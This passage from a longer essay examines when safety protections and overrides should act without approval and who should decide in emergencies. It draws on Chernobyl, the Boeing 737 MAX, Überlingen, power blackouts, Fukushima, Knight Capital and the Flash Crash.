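Process safety courses often use the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 as a warning against overrides. IChemE, for example, says that staff padlocked the emergency cooling valves and disabled most of the emergency shutdown systems so that they could run a test, and repeat it if necessary. *INSAG-7* (1992), a report by a safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, corrected much of this account, including parts of the group's own earlier report.

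The group found that the plant's rules allowed staff to block the emergency cooling with the Chief Engineer's authorisation, which they had. It believed blocking the cooling had no effect on the accident. At such low power, normal procedures required staff to block another protection, which would have shut down the reactor when the turbines stopped. Had that protection been active, it might only have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner.

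That was possible because the emergency shutdown was dangerous. Each control rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs some neutrons, so the reaction there briefly became stronger. The rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

For a safe shutdown, the operators had to keep at least the equivalent of 15 rods partly inserted. Calculations after the accident put the figure at eight just before the test, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*. The operators probably didn't know the figure was so low. The computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it, was about 50 metres from the control desk and had become unreliable. Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident* adds that the design had no automatic protection against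 a low figure.

The test began at 1:23:04 a.m. Someone pressed the shutdown button 36 seconds later, which sent the control rods into the reactor, and within three seconds the instruments registered a runaway surge in power. The advisory group thinks that inserting the rods most likely made the surge destructive, though it accepts that this may never be known for certain. Engineers at another plant had discovered in 1983 that inserting the rods could increase power. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but never made them.

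Chernobyl therefore complicates both halves of the rule. A protective action probably completed the disaster, and the best-known override had the kind of approval the rule requires. The approval was still a poor one, because the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours with its emergency cooling blocked, which the test plan did not include. The group saw this as a sign that the plant did not take safety seriously.

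### Bypass rules and the first 30 minutes

The international standard for safety systems in the process industries, IEC 61511, addresses this weakness by setting conditions for a bypass. A plant may keep running with a protection bypassed only if a hazard analysis shows that other measures reduce the risk enough. The company must authorise the bypass, set a maximum time for it, make it visible to the operators and log it. For example, while a technician replaces a pressure sensor, the company might post an operator with a shut-off switch beside a separate gauge for up to four hours.

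Some invented figures show why the time limit matters. Suppose a dangerous rise in pressure happens once in ten years and the automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred. The expected rate is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year. With the shutdown bypassed and nothing in its place, the rate is 0.1 a year, a hundred times higher. A bypass that lasts 1% of the year, or about 88 hours, adds roughly another 0.001 accidents, doubling the annual risk.

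On an ordinary day, the chance that the plant will need the shutdown in the next hour is about 1 in 88,000. When the pressure is already abnormal, it might be 1 in 10. An hour's bypass that is almost harmless in normal operation could therefore be reckless in an emergency, which is the strongest argument for checking overrides more carefully than usual at such times.

In Germany and several other countries, nuclear engineers assume that operators will do nothing useful for the first 30 minutes after a fault, so the automatic systems must keep the reactor safe for that long. This gives the operators time to find out what has happened. The Chernobyl reactor fell far short of this standard because preventing a power surge depended on quick action by the staff. The IAEA's advisory group called this an unacceptable conflict with the principle that safety systems must act automatically.

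Under the practice, operators don't need to act, but they still can. At Three Mile Island, operators did the damage by acting too early.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airline crashes show what can happen when automation is wrong and pilots must override it quickly. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when it seemed too high relative to the airflow. Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. Although MCAS was not strictly a protection system, it acted like one and did not need the pilots' permission.

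MCAS took its reading from one of two sensors on the nose, and in both accidents that sensor gave a wrong reading. The pilots could raise the nose with switches on the control column, but MCAS could push it down again a few seconds after they released the switches. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, but had left MCAS out of their manuals.

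The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash. They cut the electric power to the tail, as instructed, which stopped MCAS. But they were flying so fast that they couldn't turn the tail back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Requiring extra checks on overrides would have been useless or worse here, because the crews needed an override that was quick, obvious and effective. Boeing's redesign gave pilots a better one by limiting how far MCAS could move the tail, so that they could always counter it with the control column. The new version also compares both sensors, does nothing if they disagree too much, and acts only once for each high reading.

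Auto GCAS and the original MCAS were both designed to take control without permission, but Auto GCAS checks its data first and does nothing if the data are doubtful. The original MCAS did not use the reading from the aircraft's second sensor, which could have exposed the fault.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo aircraft were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller noticed the danger and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems, which coordinated with each other, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction to descend, while the cargo crew followed their system. Both aircraft descended and collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

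The controller, working alone at two screens far from the aircraft, had less information than the collision-avoidance systems on board and could not see what they had advised. His instruction would have been reasonable if the systems had not existed, but once they had coordinated the two aircraft, a crew that obeyed him undid the coordination.

The guidance available to the Russian crew did not make clear whether the collision-avoidance system or the controller took priority, so they were not simply being reckless. International rules now say that pilots must follow the system even if a controller tells them to do the opposite.

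Still, the cargo crew followed their system and died. A manoeuvre that is safe if both crews obey can be fatal if one does not. Later software can reverse its advice if the other aircraft moves the wrong way. Fighter-jet engineers faced a similar problem when they combined Auto GCAS with a system for avoiding other aircraft. Air Force Magazine explains that pulling up to avoid the ground could cause a mid-air collision, so the second system can choose from nine manoeuvres, and the engineers had to decide which system should take priority.

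### Why may grid operators cut power without asking?

On 14 August 2003, overloaded power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut down one after another. The alarm software at the local utility, FirstEnergy, had failed, and its operators did not realise how serious the situation was. Shortly after 4 p.m. another major line disconnected, and within minutes the failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, cutting power to about 50 million people.

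The US–Canadian investigation found that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last line failed might have prevented the wider blackout, which interrupted more than 60,000 megawatts. FirstEnergy's operators already had the authority to make the cut but didn't use it, and the area had no automatic scheme to do it. The investigators also recommended protecting operators who cut power under approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation. An operator who blacks out a city to prevent something worse may never be able to prove that it was necessary, so the threat of blame can delay the decision as much as a rule requiring approval.

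The same blackout shows how automatic protection can do harm. The relays that disconnected the lines protected each one from damage but pushed its load onto the neighbouring lines, which overloaded in turn. The relay on the last major line in Ohio had treated a heavy load and low voltage as a short circuit.

Texas came close to a similar collapse on 15 February 2021, when extreme cold disabled many of the state's power stations and their gas supplies. The grid operator, ERCOT, began ordering utilities to cut off customers at about 1:20 a.m. Just before 2 a.m., the frequency fell to 59.302 Hz, barely above the level at which the automatic relays would have acted. It stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, more generators could have disconnected, and the whole grid might have failed. ERCOT did not have time to ask state officials to approve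 each order.

The cuts kept the grid running but also did great harm. Millions of people lost power in freezing weather, many of them for days, and the state linked 246 deaths to the storm, though not all of them to the lack of electricity. Some cuts also hit facilities that supplied gas to power stations, which made the shortage worse. Nobody can properly review a list of circuits in the middle of an emergency, so regulators and utilities need to check months ahead which customers the operators will disconnect and which they must spare. The operators can then act on the list without asking permission.

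### When is permission unnecessary?

These cases suggest three conditions for letting protection act without approval. One is a known safe direction, which must hold in every state where the protection might act. At Chernobyl, inserting the rods was safe in most states, but not in the state the reactor was in. The direction must also be safe for the whole system, since disconnecting a line can save the line but bring down the grid. If the safe direction changes during the emergency, as it does at V1 on a runway, the designers must show that the computer can detect whether the change has happened.

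Independent sensors are the second condition. Suppose that a sensor gives a false alarm 1% of the time, and that the protection acts only if at least two of three sensors agree. If their errors are independent, the chance of a false action at any moment is

*3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003*

Suppose protection acts only when at least two of three sensors detect danger, and each sensor has a 0.01 chance of a false alarm. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of a false action is about 0.0003, roughly one-thirtieth of the chance with a single sensor, and the protection still works if one sensor misses a real danger. But if a tenth of the false alarms have a cause that affects all three sensors, the chance of a false action rises to about 0.0012, four times as high. Ice was a shared cause of this kind on Air France 447, where it obstructed the speed probes. Adding more sensors of the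 same kind would not remove the shared cause, so engineers try to include one that measures something different.

The third condition is that the trigger has been tested. Before Auto GCAS entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here that limit is about 0.18%, or one in 560. This estimate assumes that the test flights resembled real emergencies, and the tests couldn't reveal faults in conditions that nobody thought to try. Earlier research included more than 2,500 other automatic recoveries, Skoog notes, which makes such a fault less likely but doesn't rule it out.

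Protection that meets all three conditions should act without permission. Anyone who wants to switch it off in an emergency should have to show, from a separate measurement, that it is acting wrongly or is no longer needed. This requirement would have kept the pumps running at Three Mile Island. If a function fails one of the conditions, as MCAS did because it relied on a single sensor, designers should limit what it can do and let the people operating the system switch it off immediately, without a second person's approval.

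## Who should decide in a fast-moving accident, the people on site or those above them?

Designers can automate an emergency action only if they have anticipated it. In March 2011, workers at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in Japan used fire engines to pump seawater into an overheating reactor, a step the plant's accident plans did not cover. Somebody has to decide whether to improvise like this, and the people nearest the equipment may disagree with the managers and ministers above them. The people on site can see things that no report conveys, but their superiors may know about other reactors, other towns or side effects that nobody on site has considered.

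### Who decides on an aircraft carrier?

In 1984, Todd LaPorte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that do hazardous work but have few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, they looked at nuclear power stations, electricity networks and air traffic control. LaPorte, a former Marine Corps pilot, also got the team aboard two US Navy aircraft carriers.

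*Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (LaPorte and Consolini, 1991) describes three ways of working that these organisations switch between. On a quiet day, orders pass down the ranks and people follow written procedures. When the tempo rises, for example because many aircraft are landing in quick succession, rank counts for less and authority moves to whoever has the skill the task needs. In a recognised emergency, such as a fire on deck, the crew switch to duties they have rehearsed many times.

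Once the crew of an aircraft carrier recognise an emergency, they mostly carry out decisions that someone made beforehand. People who want to leave decisions to the staff on the spot often cite carriers, but the high-tempo pattern they rely on describes busy operations rather than emergencies.

*Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, a study based on observations of two nuclear-powered carriers, reports that the way decisions were made changed often and that even men at the lowest levels could make important ones. In the best-known example, a junior sailor who sees a danger on deck can stop a landing without asking. The aircraft then flies round and tries again, so a mistaken veto usually wastes only a few minutes. The same sailor may not be the right person to decide on an action that has no such fallback.

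When traffic is heavy, colleagues and supervisors stand behind an air traffic controller, watch the same screen and point out aircraft that are getting too close to each other. The controller still makes the decisions and doesn't wait for anyone's approval.

The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good safety records, so their fieldwork cannot show whether less safe organisations worked in the same way. They also saw many busy days but hardly any disasters. Flight Safety Australia quotes Navy figures showing that the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Those totals are not adjusted for how many aircraft it flew, and better aircraft and flight decks must explain part of the fall. Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* credits the project with reviving the close study of normal operations in hazardous work, but also describes a controversy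 over its findings.

### When do senior doctors take over?

Authority on a carrier may move down to a junior specialist, but in a trauma unit it tends to move up as the patient gets worse. In *Dynamic Delegation*, Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006) studied the teams that receive badly injured patients at an American centre with more than 7,000 admissions a year. They used a pseudonym for the centre, but the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton identifies it as the Shock Trauma Center in Baltimore.

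Any of three doctors can lead such a team, but only one leads at a time. The attending surgeon has the most experience, the fellow is a qualified doctor in an extra year of training, and the resident is still learning a specialty. A senior doctor can hand the lead to a junior one and take it back minutes later, but a junior doctor can never take it from a senior one.

In one case, a helicopter brought in the victim of a car crash. The attending surgeon sat about eight feet from the bed with a soda, writing notes, while the fellow led the treatment. When the patient moaned, the surgeon went to the bedside, questioned the fellow, ordered tests and procedures, and then sat down again.

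Klein and colleagues found that senior doctors were more likely to take over when the patient's condition was urgent or unfamiliar. They were more likely to hold back if they trusted the junior doctor and felt able to correct any mistake. One fellow compared supervising residents to teaching someone to drive, and said that they get "enough rope to hang themselves but not enough to hang the patient". Temperament also mattered, as some senior doctors liked control more than others.

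Senior doctors watch more closely and decide more as the danger grows, which is a form of tightening. This causes little delay because the senior doctor is usually a few steps away, has often seen the patient already and can treat them directly. The team also has a written routine for roughly the first ten minutes, so nobody needs to ask what to do first.

Klein and her colleagues interviewed 33 people and spent about 250 hours watching the treatment of some 175 patients. Partway through, they asked staff whether their tentative conclusions were right. About 40% called them entirely accurate, and the others suggested changes. Asking staff was a sensible way to catch misunderstandings, though it may also have encouraged them to agree. The researchers saw few conflicts or errors, but they did not measure whether patients did better than they would have with the attending surgeon in charge throughout.

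Yun, Faraj and colleagues reached a similar view after six months of observation (*Team leadership and coordination in trauma resuscitation*, 2003). They judged that firm direction works better when the patient is severely injured or the team is inexperienced, and that more freedom for the team works better otherwise. The two studies share an author, Yan Xiao, so they are not fully independent.

Post, De Smet and colleagues tested 72 teams in simulated crises for *Participative or Directive Leadership Behaviors for Decision-Making in Crisis Management Teams?* (2022). Teams made faster and more accurate decisions under leaders who gave directions when the crisis was familiar, but were more accurate under leaders who asked for their views when it was unfamiliar. The trauma surgeons, however, tended to take over in unfamiliar cases.

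The two results are compatible if the senior person takes charge but keeps asking questions, as the surgeon did with the fellow. The carriers and the trauma unit also differ less than they seem to, because in both, authority moves to the most skilled person available. In a hospital, that person is usually the most senior.

### Can control be central and local at once?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies place conflicting demands on whoever runs them. In a complex system, parts affect each other unexpectedly, so operators need the freedom to investigate and improvise. In a tightly coupled system, each event quickly leads to the next with little slack, so people have to respond together and at once, which Perrow thought required central control. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow concluded that no organisation could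 meet both demands, that serious accidents were therefore inevitable, and that societies should give up nuclear power.

LaPorte and Consolini answer that an organisation can make decisions centrally at one time and locally at another. This only partly meets the objection, because Perrow's plant needs both at the same moment. The psychologist Karl Weick (1987) proposed instead that the centre train everyone in the same assumptions and then let them decide, so that staff on site tend to choose what the centre would have chosen. That should work for situations that resemble the training, but Perrow was most worried about those that don't.

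Klein and colleagues suggest that strict ranks and flexibility can support each other. The trauma doctors could pass the lead between them without arguing because everyone knew who outranked whom. Klein and colleagues compare the doctors with the firefighters in a 2001 study by Bigley and Roberts, whose commanders moved people between fixed roles and let experienced subordinates improvise within limits. Authority could also pass to someone of lower rank who knew more about the problem.

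Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers, partly for confusing reliability with safety. A pump can run reliably while filling the wrong tank, and a crew that always follows its procedure is unsafe if the procedure is wrong.

Perrow's conflict is hardest to avoid when one decision depends on two kinds of knowledge held by different people. At Fukushima Dai-ichi, several damaged reactors needed the same fire engines, batteries and skilled workers. The plant manager had to decide which reactor came first, but the control room crews knew more about what each reactor was doing. A crew's decision about one pump could upset the plan for the whole site.

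### Who wanted to stop the seawater at Unit 1?

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off the power that Fukushima Dai-ichi needed to cool its reactors. The plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, ran the response from an emergency centre in a separate building. The control rooms reported to the centre by telephone, and a video link connected the centre to the Tokyo headquarters of TEPCO, the plant's owner.

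A government-appointed committee investigated the accident. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of its interim report of December 2011, gives the following times for the seawater at Unit 1 on 12 March:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:36 | An explosion wrecks the hoses just as the seawater line is almost ready |
| About 17:20 | Yoshida orders his staff to resume the preparations |
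| About 17:55 | The industry minister orders TEPCO to fill the reactor with seawater |
| About 19:04 | The new line is ready and injection begins |
| Soon afterwards | TEPCO's liaison at the prime minister's office asks Yoshida to stop |
| About 19:27 | TEPCO tells the government that injection has stopped |
| About 20:20 | Yoshida announces that injection will resume |

The liaison, Ichiro Takekuro, had been in a meeting with the prime minister, Naoto Kan, who asked whether seawater might restart the chain reaction. The chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission replied that this was not much of a worry, and both he and Takekuro said getting water in should take priority. Kan was not fully convinced. Takekuro knew the explosion had damaged the hoses and said they might have an hour or two to decide, so the meeting adjourned until about 19:30.

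During the break, Takekuro telephoned Yoshida to ask about the injection and learned it had already begun. He asked Yoshida to stop because the discussion was still going on. Yoshida consulted headquarters and a TEPCO vice-president, who said they had no choice but to suspend the injection until the prime minister approved it.

Yoshida feared that the seawater pumping might not start again if it stopped. He quietly told the man in charge of it to ignore his next order, then ordered him to stop, loudly enough for the whole room to hear. The seawater kept flowing, and only a few people knew. Kan approved the injection soon after the meeting resumed. The committee had not yet interviewed Kan when it wrote this account, which it called tentative.

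Nobody at the prime minister's office had decided against seawater. In effect, Takekuro treated a possible veto as a requirement for prior approval, so he took the lack of a decision from the meeting as a reason to stop. The minister had already ordered the injection, and by about 19:15 officials in the basement of the office knew that it had begun, but the news did not reach the people deliberating on the fifth floor.

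Kan's question was reasonable, but his advisers could have answered it while the water was flowing. At about 20:45, the station decided to add boric acid, which absorbs neutrons and so guards against a renewed chain reaction, to the seawater. If Yoshida had obeyed the order to stop the injection, the reactor might have gone without water for about an hour.

How much that hour of pumping helped is less certain, because TEPCO later concluded that some of the water from the fire engines had run off into other pipes before reaching the reactor. Yoshida's decision was sound given what he knew, but the outcome does not prove that it limited the damage.

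The secrecy was also risky because headquarters, the government and most of Yoshida's own staff believed that no water was going into Unit 1, and any of them might have made a bad decision on that basis. TEPCO then described the earlier pumping as a test, which would have misled anyone who relied on that account alone. If Yoshida had openly refused to stop, the water would have kept flowing and everyone would have known about it, although he may have expected headquarters to insist that he stop.

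### Who knew about the pump at Unit 3?

A few hours later, a control room crew made the opposite kind of decision. Unit 3 still had a working high-pressure pump, which ran on steam from the reactor. By the evening of 12 March, reactor pressure had fallen to between 0.8 and 0.9 megapascals, below the pump's design minimum of about 1.03. At about 20:36, the water gauge lost power, so the crew could no longer tell whether enough water was going in. They feared the pump would break down.

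They planned to stop the high-pressure pump, open a relief valve to lower the pressure further, and inject water with a diesel fire pump. The valve's indicator lamp was lit, so they believed they could open the valve from the control room. They stopped the high-pressure pump at about 02:42 on 13 March and tried the valve at about 02:45 and 02:55, but it didn't open. The committee thinks the batteries had enough charge to light the lamp but not to open the valve.

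With the valve shut, the pressure rose to 4.1 megapascals within about an hour, too high for the fire pump, which could reach only about 0.61. The crew could not restart the high-pressure pump either, probably because starting it took more power than the batteries had left. According to the Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, the reactor received no water for more than six hours.

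The plant's rules let shift supervisors decide for themselves in an accident, except that they had to consult the emergency centre about actions with a great effect on the reactor. The crew did consult someone there, but the interim report shows that the message did not travel far:

| Who | When they knew |
|---|---|
| The Unit 3 control room crew | They made the decision |
| Some of the emergency centre's operations team, including an off-duty shift supervisor | Before the shutdown |
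| The head of the operations team | About 03:55 |
| Yoshida | About 03:55 |
| TEPCO headquarters | About 03:55, by video link |

The operations team members who knew of the plan to stop the pump had agreed to it provided the crew could open the valve and use the fire pump. Nobody checked whether the crew could do this before stopping the pump. These team members were so absorbed in the crisis that they did not tell their own chief, even after the valve had twice failed to open.

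The chief learned of the shutdown about 73 minutes after it happened and asked how the pump had stopped. A colleague answered *shudo* (manually), but in the noisy room the chief heard *jido* (automatically) and announced that to everyone. Yoshida and headquarters therefore did not know that the crew had chosen to stop the pump.

Yoshida had prioritized Unit 1 because he was relying on this pump to keep Unit 3 cool. As soon as he learned that it had stopped, he ordered his staff to prepare a seawater line and find batteries for the relief valve. The valve opened at about 09:00, once they had restored its power. If he had known about the plan before 02:42, he could have sent for the batteries while the pump was still running. The operators could have told him about the plan without waiting for his permission.

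The crew had good reason to worry about the pump, which might have failed anyway. But they had been running it for about 14 hours, so they probably had a few minutes to try the valve. At the nearby Fukushima Dai-ni plant, which the tsunami also hit, staff generally made sure the new injection method worked before they gave up the old one. One of them told the committee this was "the very natural thing to do".

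The dangerous proposal at both Unit 1 and Unit 3 was to stop the water. It came from above at Unit 1, which alone would suggest that superiors should keep out, and from the control room at Unit 3, which alone would suggest that they should be more involved. One rule, applied to the vice-president as well as the crew, would have given the right answer both times: nobody may stop the cooling until a replacement is working, unless the cooling is plainly doing harm.

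### What happened to the local headquarters?

Under Japanese law, the prime minister heads the national response to a nuclear emergency and may delegate some powers to the head of a local headquarters near the plant. Under the government's manual, the nuclear regulator, NISA, was responsible for obtaining the prime minister's decision to delegate, and the annual national drill included this step.

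On 11 March, NISA's staff drafted the document delegating powers to the local headquarters. They took it along when the industry minister went to see Kan at about 17:42 to ask him to declare an emergency, but they missed the chance to ask for his approval and never went back for it. Officials at the local headquarters repeatedly asked what had happened. Eventually they consulted the regulator's emergency centre in Tokyo and made decisions about evacuation and other measures as if they had received the powers.

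The Investigation Committee could not fully explain the lapse. It suggested that the emergency centre of the regulator, NISA, was in chaos and that staff there did not grasp how important the procedure was. The committee called NISA's neglect an important problem because it could have made the local response harder.

The officials' assumption probably did less harm than waiting for the document would have, since people living near the plant needed instructions quickly. But anyone who wanted to challenge an evacuation order could have questioned whether the officials had the power to give it. The problem was that the rule required a signature at the busiest moment of the emergency. If the law had made the delegation automatic once the prime minister declared an emergency, it would not have depended on NISA remembering a document.

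Delegating the powers would not have been enough, however. The local headquarters was supposed to work from an off-site centre. The manual had assumed that this centre would function, but it did not function properly in the first days.

### How did the inquiries divide the blame?

The committee found fault with both the site and the government. It judged the station's handling of Unit 3 "not appropriate", even allowing for the fact that Dai-ni still had outside power and its staff were under less strain. It was more forgiving of the prime minister's office, which it said had to take the lead because the off-site centre had failed. But the office had no proper system for gathering information, and ministers made most of the critical decisions in rooms away from the official crisis team.

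Japan's parliament set up a separate commission, whose 2012 report was harsher on the politicians. The report concluded that direct intervention by the prime minister's office had taken up the on-site staff's time and confused the chain of command. It attributed the accident mainly to how the industry and its regulators worked, and less to any individual's incompetence.

The two inquiries disagree partly because they emphasise different events. The telephone call about seawater supports the parliamentary commission's view that the prime minister's office hindered the response, while the shutdown at Unit 3 supports the committee's view that people on site made serious mistakes that Tokyo did not cause. The committee also criticised TEPCO's own investigation, where it found contradictions between employees' accounts and the physical evidence.

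The longest delay at Unit 1 also began on site. At about 17:12 on 11 March, Yoshida told his staff to consider using fire engines to inject water. This job was not among the defined duties of any of the plant's 12 emergency teams, and no team took responsibility for it until about 02:00 on 12 March. Steady injection of fresh water began only at 05:46, more than 14 hours after the reactor's cooling had failed.

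One reason for the lack of urgency was that the emergency centre and headquarters in Tokyo both believed the cooling was still working. The control room crew had suspected since late afternoon that it was not. The people on site were therefore divided, and those in the emergency centre made the same mistake as headquarters despite being only a short distance from the reactor.

The committee could not say whether pumping water in earlier would have prevented the explosions. It thought that doing so at Unit 1 might have slowed the damage to the core and very likely reduced the radioactive material released inside the reactor.

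### Can an adviser add scrutiny without delay?

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to have a shift technical advisor. The advisor has a degree in engineering or science, or equivalent training, and has also studied how the plant behaves in accidents. The advisor watches the instruments, tries to work out what is happening and advises the shift supervisor, but does not command the crew. The supervisor can act without waiting for advice. Even departing from the reactor's licence in an emergency requires approval from a senior operator, not the advisor.

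On the earlier emergency figures, a person who must approve each action, and who catches half of the wrong ones but blocks a tenth of the sound ones, would gain 5 units before any loss from delay. If that person took 30 seconds, the result would be a net loss of 25 units. If an adviser made the same judgements while the supervisor kept working and followed only half of the advice, the gain would be 2.5 units, with no delay. The person approving would have to answer within 2.5 seconds to do better.

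Advice also takes time, but only when the adviser objects, which happens for about one action in eight in this example. If each objection leads to a ten-second discussion, the average loss is 1.25 units, so the adviser is still worth having.

The nurses in the Baltimore trauma unit play a similar part. They rank below the residents, but many have more experience. They tell a resident who is making a mistake to stop, and if that fails, they fetch the attending surgeon. Klein and colleagues report that residents complain about the nurses' power, while the senior doctors defend it.

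A technical adviser who thinks the supervisor is making a grave mistake needs a way to reach someone who can overrule the supervisor, while the crew carry on with whatever is urgent. An adviser without one is easier to ignore. On Air France 447, the monitoring co-pilot repeatedly told his colleague to descend, and the aircraft still stalled.

The adviser also must not be busy running the response. In 1985 the US regulator allowed plants to give the adviser's role to one of the senior operators on shift. That person knows the plant well, and the crew may listen to them more readily. But an operator who is directing the response has less time to step back from it. Similarly, members of the operations team at Fukushima were too absorbed in their work to pass on the news about the pump.

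At Unit 3, a useful adviser would have asked whether anyone had tried the relief valve. Asking takes only a few seconds and no authority, but an adviser who took the lit lamp as proof that the valve would open, as everyone else did, would have had no reason to ask.

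## What if the automated system is itself the cause?

The argument for suspending checks depends on the emergency coming from outside the controller, as when a storm brings down a power line and the grid's automation limits the damage. If faulty automation is causing the emergency by disconnecting sound lines, it will do more damage if it can act with fewer checks, so the argument for tightening oversight is much stronger.

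In the value-of-a-check formula, *D*, the loss from delay, is positive when the emergency has an outside cause, because harm grows while the controller waits. When the controller itself is the cause, delaying its actions prevents harm, so *D* is negative. The 30-second check in the earlier emergency example lost 25 units. If each second of delay saves one unit instead, the same check gains 10 − 5 + 30 = 35 units. This still assumes that only one action in twenty is wrong, which is far too low an error rate for a controller that is causing the emergency.

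It is often hard to tell during an emergency whether the automated system is causing the problem or responding to it. A falling price, for example, looks the same on a screen in either case, and trading software may be doing both.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital traded shares that no customer had ordered. Knight lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, set out what happened in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

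The software was a router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight was adding code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left in the router. Power Peg used a counter to track when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

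The router ran on eight servers. In the days before the launch, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required it.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept buying and selling after it had filled the customers' orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router.

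Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to an order, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise an automatic alert, and during heavy trading it lagged and showed wrong figures.

Knight kept the router connected to the market while its technicians looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg started on those servers too. They had reasonably suspected the code that went live that morning, but because the router was still trading, their wrong guess led to further losses.

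The router had made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others and would have to buy those shares back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by over 10%.

The router made about 1,500 trades a second, so nobody could have approved them individually. A fixed limit could have stopped them. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the positions collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The positions grew fast enough, on average, to pass $2 million in about a second. The account also held trades from other sources, so an automatic stop might sometimes have triggered needlessly. Knight already accepted that risk in one of its trading groups, where some strategies shut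 down automatically when they passed their limits.

The SEC also found that Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute the system stayed connected, so the technicians would have done better to disconnect it first and look for the cause afterwards.

Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they met the SEC's rules, but the reviewers had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, one of its trading desks had mistakenly used leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. As at Louisville, the company fixed the system that had failed but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule on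 brokers' access to markets.

### The Flash Crash

Two years earlier, on 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling when they dropped about another 5% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The trouble centred on E-Minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. A fund manager had set a program to sell 75,000 of them at a pace tied to the volume of trading, whatever the price. Other automated traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

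The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated jointly. According to passages of their report in Mother Jones' *What caused flash crash* (2010), the program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, in the steepest part of the fall. Investors looking to reduce their holdings sold 30,000 more contracts than those looking to increase theirs bought. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds that this selling was 13 times its level in the same minutes of the previous three days, and the buying was 10 times its level.

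At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause brought buyers back by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. It has an interest in saying so, but a slide by the SEC (2010) also dates the rebound from the pause. The timing suggests that the pause helped, although nobody can know whether prices would have turned a few seconds later without it. The program that had done so much of the selling kept running until 2:51, while prices were rising, so the recovery didn't depend on switching it off. The recovery required more buyers, and the pause may have given them time to arrive.

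The five-second stop covered the futures but not the shares. Buyers for many shares disappeared at about the same time, and some shares sold for a cent because the only bids left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trade in a volatile share, but other exchanges did not use it. Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* reports the regulators' early hypothesis that slowing trade on only one exchange had made matters worse. A halt can protect one part of a system at the expense of the rest, as the relays did in the 2003 blackout when they protected single lines and overloaded neighbouring ones.

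### Do trading halts calm a market?

Exchanges limit sudden price movements in two main ways. A price limit forbids trades outside a set range but lets trading continue within it. A trading halt, or circuit breaker, stops trading for a time once the price has moved too far. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply near the end of the day.

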